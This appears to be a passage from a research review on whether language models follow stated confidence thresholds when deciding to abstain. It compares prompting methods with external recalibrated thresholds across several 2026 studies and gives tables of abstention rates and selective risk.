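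With the abstention reward at 0.4, raising the error penalty from 1 to 100 moves the implied threshold for answering from 0.70 to above 0.99, yet selective risk stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward to 40 lowered selective risk to 28.5%. At that reward, abstaining always scores higher than answering, since a correct answer earns only 1, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

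Zong and colleagues conclude that abstention is far more sensitive to its own reward than to the penalty for errors, which fits the flat results in RiskEval. They also saw little change when they multiplied all the payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000, but this would be true of a model that ignored the numbers as well as one that followed the rule.

The full I-CALM prompt adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with an external threshold on stated confidence, set so that both methods had the same coverage.

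| Model | Selective risk, I-CALM prompt | Selective risk, external threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The reported improvement in abstention quality, meaning the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, averages 28.7%. Quality fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model. A careful prompt can evidently help a model choose which questions to decline, but a developer who needs a particular threshold cannot set it by changing the payoffs.

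### What following a threshold requires

According to Moon, a model needs three things to follow a stated threshold and benefit from it:

- Abstention has to be an available reply.
- The model has to compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
- It needs a usable estimate of that probability and has to use it.

An abstention rate cannot show whether all three hold. In the worked example with a threshold of 0.93, the best policy abstains on 300 of the 1,000 cases and makes 15 errors, for a total loss of 36. A model that abstained on 300 random cases would have the same abstention rate but make about 55 errors, for a loss of 76. Testing only at 0.93 would also miss the fault in a model that chose the right 300 cases there but abstained on the same 300 at a threshold of 0.70, where it should abstain on only 80.

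Moon's study of November 2026 separates the requirements. It covers 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training, and some other open models with up to 32 billion. The models answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule. In half the tests, an extra line told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained.

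| Model | t = 0.50 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.50, extra line | t = 0.75, extra line | t = 0.90, extra line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention above 90% leaves little room for a further rise, but Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room and their abstention rates barely changed.

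The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer does not depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, such reversals occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version.

These models abstained about as often at a threshold of 0.50 as at 0.75, so the 91% abstention rate at 0.75 doesn't show that they were being suitably cautious. At 0.50, many of the abstentions were mistakes. Moon applied an external threshold of 0.50 to a recalibrated confidence score for the same models. Under this rule, they answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right.

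To test the second requirement, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct. Each prompt showed a question, the model's own answer and this probability (for instance, 70%), then asked whether to give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, but neither changed its abstention on real questions by more than four points. These two models could partly apply a threshold to a probability in the prompt, but they did not do the same with their own uncertainty.

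Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to average abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to say "I don't know" when the model does not know the answer, with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

Training did not remove this sensitivity. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon also asked for replies of only a few words, both versions answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, where they had answered 5% or less without that request.

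### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Other evidence suggests that confidence does influence which questions a model declines. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

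GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The prompt set no threshold, but GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it had one at about 77% confidence, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The change from answering to abstaining was gradual.

The researchers then compared Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on confident and unconfident answers, and added or subtracted the difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence and a quarter from a change in how confidence led to abstention.

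This is good evidence that something like confidence drives the decision, but the intervention may not have isolated it. The researchers sorted answers by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern they added may partly represent the choice to abstain itself.

In the last part of the March 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. They report that the models used their confidence to decide when to abstain, but did not follow the threshold exactly. Moon cites their finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

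The prompt's wording also affected abstention. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so the results for Gemma come from a prompt to which it was unusually responsive. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions without a stated threshold.

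### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can decline the questions it is least sure about while keeping nearly the same confidence threshold whatever the penalty in the prompt. Its confidence would then predict its abstentions, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but its abstention rate would stay flat as the penalty changed, as in RiskEval.

The form of the task probably explains part of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues made abstention a numbered option and told the model to compare its confidence with a percentage, which helps with Moon's first two requirements. RiskEval asked for a "best answer" and stated only points, so the model had to work out the threshold. However, Moon found little difference between points and percentages in small models. At t = 0.75, average abstention was 24% with the rule in points and 20% with the original wording.

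The models and the difficulty of the questions also differed between the studies. Kalai and colleagues tested flagship models, while RiskEval included many small or inexpensive ones. Neither study shows whether the models, the questions or the prompts made abstention rise in one and stay flat in the other. Finding out would require giving the same models both prompts on the same questions.

Moon's figures for small open models may not apply to larger ones. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But size alone did not ensure a response to the threshold, since OLMo 3.1 32B abstained on about two thirds of questions at every threshold.

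Developers have also released stronger models since Kalai and colleagues collected their commercial results in February 2026 and Wang and colleagues published theirs in January. A newer model may follow a stated threshold better, so a developer should test it before relying on either set of results. The test should use at least two thresholds and check which questions the model declines as well as how many. All five studies used questions with a single correct answer, so long replies, in which a model can hedge one claim and assert another, need a separate test.

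### Applying the threshold outside the model

A deployer who needs a particular threshold t now should apply it outside the model, by prompting the model to answer every question and releasing only the answers whose recalibrated confidence is above t. Raising t then cannot increase coverage, however the model responds to instructions about penalties.

Moon tested this design on the 12 small models. The score was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct. The table shows the saving over always abstaining, in errors per 1,000 questions, for this design and for a perfect selector that releases only the correct answers.

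| Threshold | "I abstain" line in the prompt | External threshold | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 92 | 237 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 12 | 119 |
| 0.90 | −5 | 1 | 47 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.50. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.90 neither method did much better than never answering. The last column shows how much a better score could add.

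Recalibration was essential. With the raw score, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than always abstaining, by the equivalent of 100 errors per 1,000 questions. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold, 200 labeled questions were enough to beat always abstaining, but 100 were too few.

The figures in the table come from the most favorable case, because Moon recalibrated the score on other questions from the same collection. The results were less reliable when the calibration questions came from a different collection. After calibration on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a threshold of 0.75 released answers to 29% of the PopQA questions. This was worse than always abstaining, and worse than the "I abstain" line by the equivalent of 71 errors per 1,000 questions. Answers with a score that corresponded to 80% accuracy on trivia were probably correct less often on obscure facts.

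Calibrating in the other direction made the system too cautious, which did less harm. At a threshold of 0.50 it still beat the "I abstain" line by 104 errors per 1,000 questions, and at 0.75 the two did not clearly differ. A deployer with labels from only one source cannot tell which of these cases applies.

The calibration questions should therefore come from the deployer's users, and a few hundred are a reasonable start. Before launch, the deployer can check the answers the system releases on another sample of questions. If the share of correct answers is below t, the system costs more than passing every question to a person.
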